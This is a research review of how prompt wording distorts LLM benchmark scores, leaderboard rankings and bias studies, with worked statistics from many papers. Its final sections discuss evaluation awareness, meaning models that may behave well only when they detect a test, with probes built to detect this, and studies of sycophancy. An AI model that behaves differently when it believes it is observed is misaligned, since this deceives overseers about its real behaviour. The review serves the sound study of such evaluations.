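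*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 models' scores on original questions with their average scores on paraphrases, using free-form answers. On the maths problems of GSM8K, every model scored higher with the original questions, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, eight models scored higher with the original questions and five scored lower, all by at most four points.

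Faulty paraphrases could explain part of the gap on GSM8K. People who checked about 1,250 of the paraphrases agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that the question was still the same. If a model gets 94% of the originals right, damaging a few percent of the questions would noticeably lower its score. GPT-4.1 averaged 89.7% over the wordings but got 93.6% when Faghih and colleagues took its most common result for each question, almost the same as its 94.0% on the originals. The losses therefore came from a scattered minority of wordings. Faghih and colleagues report that their conclusions held under a stricter check of the paraphrases.

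### Why a constant correction does not work

The gap between a model's default score and its average over the paraphrases varies by benchmark, so evaluators can't correct for it by always subtracting the same amount. Subtracting five points would work fairly well on GSM8K, where it would bring all 13 models within two points of their averages. On TruthfulQA, it would add more error than it removed. Qwen-3 4B scored 35.7% with the original questions and 38.6% on average, so subtracting five points would leave it about eight points too low.

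Newer models also have defaults that score too low. *AlienBench* (2026) tests creativity by asking models to describe a creature from an alien planet. Language models judge ten features of the creature, such as its metabolism and how it moves, and the score is the number of features that differ from typical life on Earth. The benchmark comes with a default prompt and five handwritten rewordings, and for all ten models the default scored below the average of the rewordings. Here are the results for five of them, with the divergence worked out from the published scores:

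| Model | Default | Mean of rewordings | Standard deviation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.26 | 4.55 | 1.04 | -0.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.07 | 3.62 | 1.11 | -0.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 4.56 | 6.13 | 1.07 | -1.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 5.16 | 6.92 | 1.00 | -1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.20 | 4.50 | 0.62 | -2.1 |

These values are rough because each model gave only ten answers per rewording and the standard deviation is based on five numbers. Even so, the errors have the same sign but very different sizes, so adding the average error to every score would help Grok 4.7 and overcorrect Claude Opus 5.5.

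A constant correction can remove only the part of the error that all models share. It can't fix a comparison between two models, because it moves both scores by the same amount. An evaluator could instead correct each model separately on each task, but finding those corrections requires running the alternative prompts, and the evaluator could then just report the average score across them.

### Who writes the alternatives

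The average over equivalent prompts depends on which prompts the evaluator includes. One of AlienBench's rewordings asks for an "organism" instead of a "creature", and all ten models gave stranger answers to it than to the default. This may be because "organism" also covers plants and microbes, in which case the prompt isn't quite equivalent. Without this rewording, the default scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and Ministral 3 14B are slightly above average instead of below.

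Similarly, for the two Llama 3.1 models in Brittlebench, the same default prompt is above average among prompts with typos but below average among GPT-4o's paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that models may process text written by a language model more easily. If they are right, a default written by a person will look worse among alternatives written by a language model than among prompts from real users.

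In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that when a language model paraphrases prompts without further guidance, the results are distributed differently from what users write. Their method makes one kind of change at a time, such as substituting synonyms, making the style more formal or rewriting in African American English. They tested nine models on MMLU and a social bias benchmark, and found that the effects differed between kinds of paraphrase and that unguided paraphrasing hid some of them. A default prompt could therefore perform typically compared with prompts written in a formal style, but unusually well or badly compared with prompts written in a dialect.

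Controlled paraphrases are also hard to get right. Chataigner and colleagues had people check 4,452 of them, then built filters to automate the checking. Of the paraphrases that switched between active and passive voice and passed the filter, the human checkers judged only 43% valid.

Faulty paraphrases may matter less when the set is large. Mizrahi and colleagues ranked the models with and without the paraphrases their annotator had rejected, and the two rankings were nearly identical. They differed more on one task, mostly because of an apparent error in LMENTRY's grading program.

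To check whether their results depended on machine-written prompts, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen wrote ten of their own per task for the BGE models. In most cases, the scores had a similar distribution, and the exceptions did not change their conclusions. But few people would type some of the machine-written prompts. The worst prompt for bge-small on Touché includes the language code "eng" and the full name of the academic competition behind the dataset. It scored 0.009, compared with 0.576 for the default. One of them reviewed 100 of the generated prompts and judged all of them acceptable. A stricter reviewer might have removed prompts like this one, which would have raised the average and made the default look less exceptional.

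## Whether one prompt for all models makes a fair ranking

A developer who picks prompts well can move a model up about one place on a leaderboard for embedding models while rival models keep their default prompts. An evaluator can remove that advantage by giving every model the same prompt or by searching for a good prompt for each model, but the two methods can produce different winners.

### What each method measures

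A shared prompt saves the work of searching for alternatives, and anyone with the text can repeat the test. It also rules out comparisons like Google's, in which Gemini Ultra had a more elaborate prompt than GPT-4. Aali and colleagues report that HELM's designers also wanted developers to build models that work with generic prompts and need no "model-specific incantations". On this view, a model that fails with a plain prompt has a real weakness that the ranking should reflect.

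The objection to a shared plain prompt is that it may be clearer to some models than to others. Instruction-tuned models score a few points higher when a prompt uses wording from their own training data, which differs between developers. Sadjoli and colleagues mention that Claude models prefer XML tags, which are labels in angle brackets around each part of a prompt. A shared prompt without these tags may therefore be less clear to Claude models than to others.

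A leaderboard that gives every model the default prompt, $p_0$, looks for

$$m_{\text{shared}} = \arg\max_m\, S(m, p_0)$$

which is the model with the highest score under that one prompt. If each model has its own prompt $p_m$, the winner is

$$m_{\text{own}} = \arg\max_m\, S(m, p_m), \qquad p_m = F(p_0,\, m,\, \text{training questions},\, \text{validation questions})$$

$F$ is the prompt optimizer. A typical optimizer starts from $p_0$ and runs the model on some training questions. It passes the mistakes to another language model, which generates a new instruction, and keeps that instruction if it scores higher on the validation questions. It then repeats these steps. Some optimizers also try different worked examples.

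Suppose model A scores 80 with the default prompt and 82 with a prompt written for it, while model B scores 74 and 85. A leads by six points with the default prompt, but B leads by three when each model has its own. A is the better choice for someone who types quick questions that resemble the default, while B is better for a company that will write one prompt and run it a million times.

An optimizer picks only the best of the prompts it tried, judged on a limited set of questions, so the prompt it picks can score lower than the default prompt on the real test.

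### Five models on eight tasks

Sadjoli and colleagues ran the comparison on five models from 2024, three closed and two with open weights, using three public benchmarks and five of SAP's internal datasets. GPT-4o served as the optimizer's critic. In each of 24 steps, it proposed a new instruction based on five training questions, and the program tested it on up to 100 validation questions.

These are the winners before and after, with Kendall's tau between the two rankings:

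| Task | Test questions | Best, shared prompt | Best, own prompt | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 300 | B | D | 0.11 |
| Elementary science (OpenbookQA) | 500 | C | B | -0.11 |
| Five MMLU subjects | 833 | C | B | 0.40 |
| Turning requests into database queries | 56 | C | E | 0.00 |
| Sorting requests to a digital assistant | 158 | B and C tied | B | 0.95 |
| Answering from product documentation | 61 | A and D tied | A | 0.53 |
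| Advising on company products | 74 | C | E | -0.40 |
| Extracting data from delivery notes | 96 | D | D | 0.40 |

The average tau is 0.23. Sadjoli and colleagues also optimized instructions and worked examples together on the three public benchmarks, starting from a prompt with randomly chosen examples, and the average tau was 0.36. They conclude that evaluators who want to choose the best model for an application should optimize the prompt for each model.

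Five models make only ten pairs, so each pair that changes order lowers tau by 0.2 (ties produce the values in between). An average of 0.23 means about four pairs in ten changed order, and 0.36 means about three. If we treat the eight tasks as a random sample of possible tasks, the 95% interval around 0.23 runs from about -0.1 to 0.6, which covers everything from unrelated rankings to fairly similar ones.

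Some of the models also had nearly equal scores before optimization. On GSM8K, the best and worst were 13 correct answers apart out of 300, and each score had a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a different 300 questions might have reordered them considerably with the same prompt. On the product-advice task, where GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5, models A and B finished 0.34 points apart after optimization, a difference of one grade on one answer. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimization once, so it is unknown how much of the reordering a second run would reproduce. Outsiders can't rerun the experiment because the models' names are confidential. It is also unclear whether GPT-4o, which wrote the prompts and graded two of the tasks, was one of the five models.

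The largest gains seem to come from changes to the answer format. Model B rose from 24.6% to 73.1% on delivery notes after the new prompt stopped it from filling in "null" values. On GSM8K, the grader took the last number in an answer as the result. In one example, model D correctly found that 91 trees were left but ended its sentence with "after 10 years", so the grader took 10 as the answer. Its optimized prompt included an instruction to make the final answer stand out at the end, and the same calculation was then marked correct. This helps a company whose software reads answers that way, but model D did not get better at maths.

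The opposite also happened. With optimized examples on MMLU, model E tended to answer all the worked examples before the real question, and the grader scored only the first answer.

A better shared prompt would have fixed some of these problems for everyone. Model A scored 66.4% on OpenbookQA with the original instruction and 96.8% after optimization, but it scored 97.4% with the original instruction and a few untuned examples. Averaged over the five models, GSM8K scores were 82.3% with the plain shared prompt, 87.8% with optimized instructions, 88.9% with optimized instructions and examples, and 90.5% with the shared prompt and untuned examples. The untuned examples had the highest average on OpenbookQA as well. (The published MMLU scores are unusable for this comparison, because three of their four columns repeat the GSM8K numbers.)

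Judging by the published scores, a company that chose a model with the shared prompt and then optimized the prompt only for that model would lose 5.2 points on database queries, 3.3 on GSM8K and 3.0 on product advice. On the other four tasks with usable scores, it would lose less than a point. These figures assume that the company keeps the original prompt wherever the optimized one is worse. The database result is the least reliable because the test included all 56 available questions, and the optimizer had trained on some of them.

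### How much comes from asking for reasoning

Aali and colleagues ran a larger and cleaner comparison, with six models and seven benchmarks of 308 to 1,000 questions each. They changed HELM's prompt in steps. First they put its instruction into the structured layout of DSPy, a program for building and optimizing prompts. Then they added a request to reason step by step. Finally, they let one optimizer choose worked examples and another choose both the instruction and the examples. These are the average scores over the seven benchmarks, in percent:

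| Model | HELM's prompt | New layout | Asked to reason | Optimized examples | Optimized instruction and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 |
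| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 |
| Average | 60.5 | 61.4 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 66.2 |

Using each model's best prompt instead of HELM's raised scores by an average of 6.1 points. The shared prompt that asked for reasoning raised them by 5.7. A further test on MedCalc-Bench, the medical calculation benchmark, suggests that optimizing the prompt helps little if the model doesn't reason. GPT-4o averaged 19.9% over three prompts without reasoning, two of them optimized, and 26.8% over three prompts with reasoning.

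o3 Mini gained the least, at 2.3 points, and its best average came from the new layout alone. Asking it to reason lowered its score by half a point, well within the margin of error. As the only reasoning model of the six, o3 Mini had therefore had an advantage with HELM's prompt. Its lead over Qwen3 4B shrank from 23 points to 14 when everyone received the request. Most leading models now reason by default, so this particular kind of unfairness is probably smaller today, at least when evaluators leave the reasoning switched on.

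The order of the models is the same in every column of the table, but Aali and colleagues report that it shifted on five of the seven individual benchmarks when each model had its best prompt. A count from their published scores shows that 13 of the 105 pairs changed order, for an average tau of 0.75. The SAP study's tau was much lower, at 0.23, probably because its tests were shorter and its models closer together. When the shared prompt includes the request to reason, only seven pairs are in a different order from the ranking with individual prompts, so replacing a poor shared prompt with a better one removed nearly half of the disagreement.

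Some of the reversals were tiny. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini led Claude by 0.8 points before prompt refinement and trailed it by 2.2 points afterward, but each score had a margin of error of nearly three points. Others are harder to dismiss, such as GPT-4o's move from 2.9 points behind Gemini on GSM8K to 6.5 points ahead.

Optimization helped more on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as a word limit. Qwen3 4B scored 65.4% with the new layout, 75.3% when asked to reason and 78.8% with an optimized prompt. Aali and colleagues point out that this is close to GPT-4o's 81.7% on the public leaderboard. But only Qwen had an optimized prompt, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model follows instructions better. It does show how much optimizing the prompt for only one model can make that model look better against another.

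All of these results come from single runs, and answers were limited to fewer than 200 tokens. Like the prompt, this limit was the same for every model, but it may have cut off models that write long solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never scored above 84.0% on GSM8K, a test of school maths, while the far smaller Qwen3 4B reached 91.9%.

### Prompts that help one model and hurt another

If a prompt optimized for one model worked equally well for all of them, evaluators could optimize once and share the result. Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, tested this in *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (2025). The models read recent news about a question and gave the probability that an event would happen. The score compared the model's forecast $f$ with the forecast $c$ of Metaculus users:

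$$100\,\big[c\,(1+\log_2 f) + (1-c)\,(1+\log_2(1-f))\big]$$

A forecast of 50% always scores 0. If users forecast 90% and the model gives the same forecast, it scores about 53. Over the 230 test questions, a model that always matched the users would have averaged 38.8.

Wilson's optimizer began with the prompt that Metaculus already used for its own forecasting programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 25 alternatives, and the optimizer scored them on 112 training questions. Gemini then altered and combined the best five, and the process continued until it had tried 100 prompts. The two best prompts for each model went on to the test:

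| Model | Original prompt | Best in training | Second best in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | -6.4 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 16.3 | 18.1 |

With the shared original prompt, DeepSeek-R1 led GPT-4.1 by about five points. With the best of each model's three prompts, GPT-4.1 led by about one point. Neither gap is conclusive, because the 90% margins of error on these scores range from 3.5 to 6.6 points. The only large and well-supported improvement came from GPT-4.1 nano's second prompt, which beat the prompt that had done best in training.

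The two prompts optimized for GPT-4.1 also raised the scores of two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, but lowered those of Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Wilson calls the pattern tentative, and only some of the differences looked statistically significant. Five models from three companies are too few to establish that prompts transfer within a company and fail outside it. DeepSeek-R1 is also weak evidence, because its own optimized prompts didn't help it either. Still, a leaderboard that gave every model the same GPT-4.1 prompt would have favoured OpenAI in this test.

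Prompts that nobody optimized for a particular model can have the same effect. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added the kind of general guidance that people often assume is harmless to the prompts of two small open models. One task was to answer questions from supplied text and cite the source, and the other was to extract data into JSON, a strict format that other programs can read. The table gives the number of cases, out of 30, that passed every check:

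| Prompt | Citing: Llama 3 8B | Citing: Qwen 2.5 7B | Extracting: Llama 3 8B | Extracting: Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific baseline | 19 | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Generic rules added | 22 | 9 | 2 | 22 |
| Full "improved" system prompt | 16 | 16 | 28 | 30 |
| Guidance written to avoid conflicts with the task | 16 | 21 | 29 | 25 |

Qwen beat Llama at citing sources by seven cases with the baseline prompt but lost by 13 with the generic rules. Qwen's drop from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance, while Llama's changes on that task could be chance. The same rules that hurt Qwen's citations greatly improved its extraction. No prompt in the table is best for both models on both tasks, so the choice of a shared prompt partly determines which model ranks higher.

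The checks behind these numbers tested for citation marks and expected words, but not for whether the source supported the answer. On extraction, the baseline failed mostly because the models wrapped their JSON in formatting marks or explanations. Commey wrote the prompts, test cases and checks, and acknowledges that a stronger baseline might have reduced or reversed some of the effects.

### Unfairness in the optimization itself

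Individual prompts replace one shared condition with several others. Every model may get the same optimizer, for example, but that optimizer may work better for some models than for others. Aali and colleagues tried a third optimizer, GEPA, on MMLU-Pro. Here are four of the six models, with scores in percent:

| Model | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 68.7 | 73.2 |
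| Qwen3 4B | 68.6 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5 | 63.4 |

With MIPROv2, the optimizer that chose both instructions and examples in the earlier table, Gemini beats GPT-4o by 6.6 points, but with GEPA it loses by 3.7. Qwen beats Llama by 12 points with MIPROv2 and loses by 8 with GEPA. Aali and colleagues reasonably take the GEPA results as further evidence that leaderboards depend on prompts. But the results also show that a ranking with optimized prompts can depend on the optimizer as much as an ordinary ranking depends on the default prompt.

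Llama's score of 56.5% is lower than the 64.7% it got with HELM's original prompt. The optimizer had only 35 training and 35 validation questions for MMLU-Pro, so it could have picked a prompt that scored well by chance. Small samples can also produce prompts with instructions that don't fit most of the questions. SAP's optimized MMLU prompt for model E tells it to link its answer to "the patient's symptoms", although four of the five subjects are unrelated to medicine.

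How much a prompt improves also depends on which model revises it and on the starting prompt. In *RLPE* (2026), several models revised the same ten prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol's revisions gained 4.4 points, Claude Opus 5's gained 4.2, and Qwen3.5 9B, a much smaller model, gained 1.3. When models revised their own prompts, the only gain above three points on any benchmark was Qwen3.5 9B's gain of about nine on a planning test, where its first prompts had been weak. A large gain from optimization can therefore mean that the starting prompt was bad for that model, and an evaluator who picks the starting prompt also influences how much each model can improve.

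Optimizing prompts for each model also requires deciding how much to search. Wilson's optimizer tried 100 prompts per model, SAP's proposed 24 instructions, and the two in the main HELM comparison ran 16 and 13 trials. Aali and colleagues' most expensive optimization cost less than $10, so cost alone is a poor reason not to optimize. But a developer with a large budget could run thousands of trials for its own model and only a dozen for a rival's, so Aali and colleagues suggest that evaluators report how much searching they did.

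A prompt can also be optimized for the wrong target. GPT-4.1's optimized prompt had raised the model's agreement with Metaculus users, but in a live tournament in autumn 2025, scored on real events, it averaged 2.76 points per question, against 4.71 for the original prompt. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review, reports these averages over about 350 questions each but gives no margin of error for the difference. Possible reasons for the lower score include outdated user forecasts and training questions that did not resemble the tournament's. The review also concludes that the choice of model matters more than the prompt, and that no prompting strategy made an older model perform as well as the best ones.

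For a general ranking, a shared prompt can provide much of the benefit of prompts optimized for each model if it states the answer format, leaves room for reasoning and works with the grader on every model. Optimizing the prompt for each model makes more sense when a team is choosing between a few close candidates and will optimize the winner's prompt anyway. The team should give each candidate the same number of trials, repeat the search to see how much the result varies, and use the optimizer it would use in production. This ranking is fair for that team's purpose, but another team with a different optimizer could reasonably choose a different model.

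## The default prompt as the control in bias and safety studies

An untested prompt can also distort a study of a single model. To test whether a model treats men and women differently, researchers often take a prompt about a man, rewrite it to be about a woman, and count how many answers change. The original prompt is the control, the baseline for measuring the effect of the rewrite. If the two prompts differ only in gender, it seems safe to attribute any difference in the answers to gender.

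*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses this design to study medical advice. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses similar pairs of prompts to train models to treat demographic groups alike. Safety researchers also use the design, for example by adding a sentence that announces a test and checking whether the model behaves better.

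An edit that changes a patient's gender also changes the prompt's wording. Small edits flip some answers when a model's top options are nearly tied, so some answers will change even if gender makes no difference to the model. Researchers can't tell how many from a single original prompt.

### Gender swaps and paraphrases on medical questions

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, compared gender swaps with paraphrases on 919 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, excluding those where gender matters to the diagnosis. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers (about 137) from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed 14.1% (about 130), a difference that could easily be chance. Without that comparison, the 14.9% would look like a serious bias.

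A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. This difference was statistically significant, so the larger model probably did react to gender. But only about 1.4 of the 7.4 percentage points exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

A model can be biased even when flip rates are equal, because a flip rate ignores the direction of each change. Suppose a model decides whether each of 100 male patients needs a scan, and paraphrasing the prompt changes 14 decisions, seven in each direction. Rewriting the patients as women also changes 14 decisions, but 13 of them go from yes to no. The flip rate is 14% in both cases, but the women get 12 fewer scans than the men.

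### How to build a matched control

Yang and colleagues add a second control, a paraphrase that changes as much of the text as the edit they want to test. They first measure the share of the original prompt's tokens that the edit changes. They then have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original, with a target of changing the same share to within half a percentage point. A program measures each paraphrase and prompts GPT-5.2 again if the paraphrase misses the target, up to 50 times.

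In one prompt, a 28-year-old woman asks about arm pain after sneezing. Swapping her gender changes one of the prompt's 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changes one token, describing the ache as "fairly intense" instead of "somewhat intense".

Paraphrases that change more of the text flip more answers. Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home when a paraphrase changed 5% of the tokens, and 14% when a paraphrase changed 60%. A one-word gender swap would therefore look harmless next to a full rewrite, even if it had a real effect.

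The next step is to measure how far each version moves the model from its original answer. Let $P_k$ be the probability of option $k$ under the original prompt and $Q_k$ its probability under the changed one. One of the measures is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both with their average, $M_k$:

$$d(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

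The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two prompts never lead to the same answer. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.95 with the original prompt, 0.85 after the gender swap and 0.90 after the paraphrase. "Yes" is the more likely answer every time, so a count of flips would be zero for both changes. But the divergence is 0.021 for the gender swap and 0.007 for the paraphrase.

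For each question $i$, they subtract the paraphrase's divergence from that of the gender swap. They then test whether the average difference is above zero:

$$\Delta_i = d_i(\text{gender swap}) - d_i(\text{paraphrase}), \qquad t = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta/\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $s_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $N$ is the number of questions. In the example, $\Delta_i$ is 0.014. Pairing the two versions of each question makes the test more sensitive, because when the model is undecided on a question, both edits tend to produce large values, and subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share.

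This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Evaluators can still compare flip rates for those models, but Yang and colleagues found in simulations that flip rates miss many real effects.

### Five significant results out of 120

Gourabathina and colleagues reported that models' treatment advice was more sensitive than clinicians' to a patient's gender and writing style. Yang and colleagues repeated part of that study with matched paraphrases, using 100 patient descriptions and two Llama 3.1 models. The models answered three yes-or-no questions about whether the patient could manage at home, should come in for a visit, and needed resources such as lab tests. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the patient sound unsure, and adding colourful language such as "wow" and "really".

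Yang and colleagues measured the change in five ways, which made 120 tests in total. Only five were significant after correcting for multiple tests, and all five involved colourful language in the smaller model. They could not distinguish the effect of either gender edit from that of a paraphrase.

The 120 tests are less evidence than they seem, because they apply five measures to the same 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Colourful language had a significant effect in two of those combinations. With 100 descriptions, the tests could also miss a modest effect, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the medical meaning would make a real effect harder to detect.

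The paraphrases matched the gender edits closely in length, with 196 of 200 within half a point of the target, but they often matched the heavier edits poorly. The colourful version of the sneezing question required 222 token changes, and the closest usable paraphrase made only 142. Part of the effect of colourful language may therefore come from the extra editing, although half of the paraphrases for the colourful edit reached at least 97% of their target.

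Another weakness of the original finding is that Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability by mutual information, which is how much the answer to one version of a prompt reveals about the answer to the other. A model that almost always answers yes gets a low value even if its answers never change between versions. If 99% of its answers are yes, mutual information can't exceed about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if half are yes. The models in the original study almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended extra resources, so some of their apparent instability probably comes from these lopsided answers.

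A study needs a paraphrase as a control even if it runs the original prompt many times. Yang and colleagues also drew ten answers to each prompt and checked whether the edits changed the answers more than chance variation between runs would. The edits did so in 14 of the 24 combinations, but in 12 of those 14 their effect was indistinguishable from that of a paraphrase. The two checks use different statistics, so part of the drop from 14 to 2 may come from the change of test.

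### Gender bias that a paraphrase does not explain

A strict control could make every effect disappear, so Yang and colleagues also tested the method on cases where the right result was obvious. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the 8B model and 96% for the 70B model, far more than after a paraphrase. Making the patient one year older had almost no effect on the answers.

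They then looked for a more realistic bias in 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, half of them men and half women. Two Qwen3 models had to pick the person's profession. Yang and colleagues measured $y$, the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse", and fitted

$$y_{\text{edited},i} - y_{\text{baseline},i} = \beta\, d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $d_i$ is +1 if the edit turns a man into a woman and -1 if it turns a woman into a man. The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, is whatever gender doesn't explain.

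Editing biographies in both directions, from men to women and from women to men, helps separate the effect of gender from the general effect of editing. Suppose any edit raises the log-odds of "professor" by 0.3, while changing a man to a woman lowers them by 0.5 and the reverse raises them by 0.5. The log-odds then change by -0.2 for biographies changed to women and by +0.8 for those changed to men. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels the 0.3, and halving the result gives the effect of gender, -0.5.

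The estimate of $\beta$ was about -0.5 for both models and was very unlikely to be due to chance. In the larger model, changing the gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did, because the log-odds were usually far from zero. The bias is therefore real but rarely affects whether the model picks professor or nurse. It could matter more in a task where the log-odds are closer to zero.

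The method gives a less clear result on DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. Changing a 60-year-old white man to a Black man raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00. None of the 14 demographic changes was significant when compared with the matched paraphrases, but these tests measured only how far decisions moved, not in which direction. Paraphrases could move individual decisions just as far in opposite directions and leave the average near zero, while a demographic change pushed most of them the same way.

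But paraphrases can also shift results in one direction. When Yang and colleagues repeated an older study of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, the paraphrases significantly changed the average probability of refusing treatment in all 28 comparisons. Settling the question for DiscrimEval would require comparing the average shifts directly.

### Measuring whether a model registers a test

A model that behaves well only during tests would make safety evaluations misleading. Some researchers therefore look for signs of a test in the model's hidden states, which are lists of numbers. They use a probe, a simple formula that reads one piece of information from those numbers.

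To build this kind of probe, researchers give the model some prompts that announce an evaluation and others that describe ordinary use. They average the hidden states for each group at a given layer and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{test}} - \bar{h}_{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = v \cdot h(x)$$

A new prompt $x$ gets a high score if its hidden state $h(x)$ points in the same direction as $v$. Researchers check how well the scores separate test questions from real user requests. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random prompt from one group scores higher than a random prompt from the other. A value of 0.5 means the probe doesn't separate the groups, and researchers report the largest distance from 0.5 at any layer.

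*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that this distance grew with model size across 15 models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no such pattern. AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as Gemma 2 models got larger, and it rose and fell across the Qwen 2.5 models.

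Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, showed that the wording of the contrasting prompts can produce either trend. Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same tasks inside each. These are the results for four sizes of Qwen 2.5 with three of the pairs. All three share the same description of a test, a trial monitored by human supervisors:

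| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | -0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | -0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first description would conclude that larger models are better at recognizing tests, while one who chose the third would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative.

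A correlation over four models is weak evidence of a trend. But when Noël split the scoring questions into halves, each pair of prompts gave similar trends on both halves (the two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.78), so the differences between pairs are not just noise from the questions. Qwen3 and OLMo-2 also showed both positive and negative correlations, although 67% and 83% respectively were positive. Larger models may therefore tend to score slightly higher, but a single pair of prompts can easily hide or exaggerate this.

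Noël also calculated how reliably the scores distinguish between models. With $k$ pairs of prompts and $n$ sets of scoring questions, the reliability is

$$R = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{mp}^2/k + \sigma_{mi}^2/n + \sigma_r^2/(kn)}$$

The variance between models is $\sigma_m^2$, while $\sigma_{mp}^2$ measures how differently the models respond to particular prompts, $\sigma_{mi}^2$ measures how differently they respond to particular questions, and $\sigma_r^2$ is the residual variance. For Qwen 2.5, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the total variance, and $R$ was 0.018 with one pair of prompts. Adding any number of questions would raise $R$ only to 0.021, while adding prompts could raise it to 0.541.

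A common standard for reliability is 0.80. Noël estimates that reaching it would take about nine pairs of prompts if models differ as much as the published scores suggest, and ten for OLMo-2. For Qwen 2.5, adding prompts alone would never be enough. These estimates come from a few small models, so they support using several prompts more strongly than they support using exactly nine.

This doesn't refute the 2025 trend, since Noël could not rerun those 15 models with other prompts. The trend survived the one possible correction, which lowered its correlation from 0.60 to 0.56. But the 2025 study includes a sign that defaults matter. Its researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates (the fixed text that marks who is speaking), and the default template gave a substantially higher score than the other two.

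The scoring questions are also a problem because the test questions are multiple-choice and the ordinary ones are real requests, so a classifier that only counts words can separate them almost perfectly. Noël shuffled the labels used to build a probe, which removed any information about testing, and the resulting scores still reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published values for four Qwen 2.5 models.

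*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the effects of a prompt's format and its purpose on probes of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and user chats, labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark's format. A second probe, trained on prompts that combined both formats with both purposes, labelled 7.2% of them as tests. It may still have learned to recognise the datasets, because its conversational test prompts all came from one source.

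Models may still be able to detect tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate the two kinds of prompt in all six models it examined, with AUROC above 0.7. It is less clear whether a probe's score measures the announcement of a test or some other feature of the prompts.

### Rewording tests of behaviour

There is less evidence on how prompt wording affects tests of behaviour such as honesty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, calls this "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect".

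In July 2026, participants in an AI safety training programme tried 26 prompt variations on 14 models, using tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Most effects were inconsistent between models and tests, but hypothetical framing consistently increased sycophancy. The increase was larger in less capable models, though a few weak Llama models largely drove that pattern.

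The project took five days and used only two or three base prompts per test. With 26 variations and three tests, about four of the 78 comparisons would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Presenting a situation as hypothetical may also change the task, since people answer hypothetical questions differently. The project's most useful feature was running each original prompt 20 times. In the sycophancy test, variations changed the scores of almost all models more than repeated runs did, but this was less clear for honesty and persuasion.

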